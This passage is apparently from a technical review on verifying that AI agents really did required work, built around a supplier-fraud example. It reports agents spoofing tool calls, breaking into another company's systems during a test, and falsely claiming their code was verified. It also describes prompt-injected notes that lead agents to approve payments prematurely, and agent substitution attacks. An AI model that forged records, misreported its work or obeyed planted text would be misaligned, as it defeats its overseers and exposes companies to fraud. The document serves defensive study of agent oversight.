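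- The version shows which supplier record and which request the agent was checking.

For step 5, the entry might look like this:

```
tool:       call_contact
arguments:  phone = 555-0142, account = 8841
result:     confirmed
time:       14:32
versions:   supplier record 7, request 2
```

The finish check would accept this entry if version 7 of the record contains that telephone number, account 8841 is the one awaiting approval, and neither the record nor the request has changed since the call. The arguments in the entry have to be the values the runtime sent to the tool. An entry that read only "called the supplier's contact" would repeat the agent's description of the number, and that description might be wrong.

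The version matters even when nobody is attacking. In four of the six unsupported reports from *AgentSWE*'s task of building a new agent, the builder said that its code worked or that it had verified it, but the code had never run in its final form. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that a genuine check can become stale when a system rolls back to an earlier saved state. In the supplier case, the finish check should require a new call whenever the versions no longer match.

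The check also has to read the runtime's own copy of the log. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that outsiders can forge tool histories in the context a model reads. The agent may tamper with its records too. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The investigation found clear signs of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agent should therefore be able to write to the log only by making real calls.

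A log entry may still record only what an agent reported. Suppose `call_contact` is an agent that speaks to the supplier and returns "confirmed". The runtime's log entry shows that the agent returned that word, but not that it called anyone. To show that the call took place, the log would also have to include the telephone system's record of it. Smyth and colleagues handled a similar problem by adding the subagents' tool calls to the main agent's transcript before measuring which files had been read.

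Even a complete record of calls may not show that the agent did the work properly. *AgentSWE* notes that a completed entry in a log of effects doesn't prove that the workspace reached the intended state. Smyth and colleagues' agents read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs in which they opened every file. But a sufficiently detailed log can be informative. The researchers planted defects in the files and recorded which lines an agent needed to see to find each one. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all these lines had reached them, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

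### Using a model to judge the log

Some questions about a log need judgement. A program can check whether the agent fetched invoices, but not whether the agent overlooked an obvious dispute in one of them. A program also can't easily match a vague planned step, such as "research the supplier's background", to particular searches. A language model can assess both by reading the plan and log together.

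*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* uses separate model judges for different aspects of a run. The plan-adherence judge checks whether the agent's actions match each step of its plan, including any revised plan. On 59 test runs from TRAIL, its scores agreed with human scores 86.4% of the time on a three-point scale. On the original four-point scale, the correlation was 0.917. Cohen's kappa was 0.77.

Human annotators had marked 65 plan-adherence errors in these runs, and the judge caught 58 of them (89%). Its precision was only 52%, which the paper attributes partly to real errors that the annotators had missed. However, the reported accuracy can be reproduced by counting only the 281 errors of all kinds that the annotators had marked, which suggests that the judge's 53 false positives were errors they had assigned to other categories. If so, the precision figure doesn't measure how often the judge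 would flag a faultless run.

Other model judges have given very different results. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector finds each checkable claim in a report and compares it with the log, citing its evidence. Using GPT-6 Astra, it scored 93% on 419 reports in macro-F1, a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims in the same material.

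Advani, by contrast, found model judges to be poor monitors. On the customer service tasks, the judges seemed to rely on confident closing language instead of verified changes in the environment. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. FaithDetector may have performed better because of its newer model, its claim-by-claim method or the different tasks, and these results don't show which matters most.

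None of these experiments planted text to mislead the judge. In the supplier case, a judge that reads the whole transcript also reads the fraudster's note, which appears to answer the judge's question of whether someone did the checks. The judge also sees a premature approval only when the note has already misled one model, and a judge that uses a similar model may do much worse on these approvals than on ordinary errors. The operator therefore needs to know how often the judge blocks approvals that the note caused. The low recovery rate in Bappy and colleagues' pipeline, despite its reviewers, gives some reason for concern.

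An operator can reduce this risk by restricting what the judge reads. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge the agent's final report and a list of the files read, which a program had computed from the tool calls, but not the transcript. A judge for the supplier agent could read the approval and the completion records without the email. The operator should also withhold the agent's explanation, since it might repeat the note. Code should decide whether the required calls took place, and the judge should only be able to add objections. A misled judge could then still miss a problem, but it couldn't override the code's finding that a call was missing.

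### Premature termination as a testable rule

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, present AgentScope, a system that searches logs for ten kinds of failure. They define each failure as a rule. For premature termination, the rule is

premature = not goalMet(output, endReq(H)),

where H is the conversation history, endReq(H) is the list of end conditions found in it, and output is the agent's last output. A language model can evaluate goalMet, which asks whether the output satisfies the conditions.

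The rule makes premature termination testable, but it tests what the agent wrote, not what it did. If the instructions ask for a decision, a reason and a confidence level, an unsupported approval that contains all three passes. A rule for the supplier agent should use the log instead:

premature = some step in R(a) has no valid completion record,

where R(a) is again the set of steps required for answer a. A program can evaluate this rule without reading the email. The operator has to write R(a) in advance, however, whereas AgentScope can work with whatever end conditions the instructions contain.

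Some of AgentScope's other rules come closer to distinguishing the four states of the telephone call. One detects tool responses that indicate an error, an empty result or a timeout, so it should catch the unanswered call. Another checks whether an action fits the purpose of the preceding step, which might catch the call to the wrong number. The rule for invalid tool calls probably wouldn't catch the wrong number, because the fraudster's number is a valid telephone number.

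Bi and colleagues tested the system on 303 runs into which they had inserted failures. With three different models, it named the right kind of failure in 42–46% of runs and found the exact step in 28–35%. A classification counted as correct if the right kind appeared anywhere among the system's predictions. A single model given the list of failure types and the whole log named the right kind in 18–21% of runs and found the exact step in 2–4%. The paper gives no separate accuracy for premature termination.

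AgentScope took between about 25 seconds and 12 minutes per run in a sample of 20. That may be fast enough for an audit, which can find approvals the company should reopen. But an audit after the payment has gone out can't replace a check before the approval takes effect.

### Would a quorum of agents help?

Bappy and colleagues propose a quorum, where several agents would have to agree before a pipeline commits to a plan, so the orchestrator wouldn't rely on a single agent's claim. They cite a 1999 protocol by Castro and Liskov, which keeps a group of computers in agreement as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty, but they didn't test a quorum of language models.

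A quorum works well if its members make independent errors. Suppose each of three agents has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a claim that the checks are complete. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts the claim with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

But three copies of one model that read the same email don't make independent errors, because text that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. In the extreme case where they always make the same choice, the probability remains 10%, and the two extra votes add cost without reducing it.

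A majority vote can make a strong attack more likely to succeed. If the attacker's text misleads each agent 84% of the time, a majority of three independent agents accepts it 93% of the time. Requiring all three to agree would lower the rate to 59%, but would also let one mistaken agent block a legitimate approval. If all three always make the same choice, the rate stays at 84% under both rules.

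An operator can make the errors less similar by using different models and, more importantly, by giving the agents different information. An agent that sees only the supplier record and the register's reply can't repeat a claim from the email. Compromised agents are a separate problem. In one version of their agent substitution attack, Bappy and colleagues replaced two of three parallel agents, and those two would have won any majority vote.

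Agreement among agents also doesn't prove that a step took place. Three agents can agree that someone called the supplier when nobody did. A quorum could still be useful for approving the original plan, because a single compromised planner could then no longer remove every check. Once the plan is approved, the runtime's log is better evidence than a vote of whether a step was done.

### What a signature proves

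The other main remedy is cryptographic attestation. Each agent signs its messages with its own secret key, and the software that delivers them rejects any message without a valid signature. Bappy and colleagues propose this as a defense against agent substitution, since an impostor would lack the key.

A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't stop an agent misled by planted text from sending a false completion signal. If the note misleads the supplier agent into reporting that it called the contact when it didn't, the report is false even though its signature is valid.

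Signatures are more useful on tool results. If the bank register signed each reply together with the account name, the account number, the time and a number unique to the query, the finish check could verify that the register had answered this query. The unique number would prevent anyone from reusing an old reply. The company would have evidence of step 4 even if it didn't fully trust its own log. Step 5 is harder to verify because a person on the telephone can't sign a reply. The company would have to rely on the telephone system's record of the number called and on whoever heard the answer.

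Bappy and colleagues also call for auditing outside the pipeline, to separate retrieved data from instructions, and for comparing the plan with the executed steps when the orchestrator collects results. They tested neither. The comparison is their most relevant proposal for forced early termination because it checks directly for missing work, but it still needs completion records that the agents can't write.
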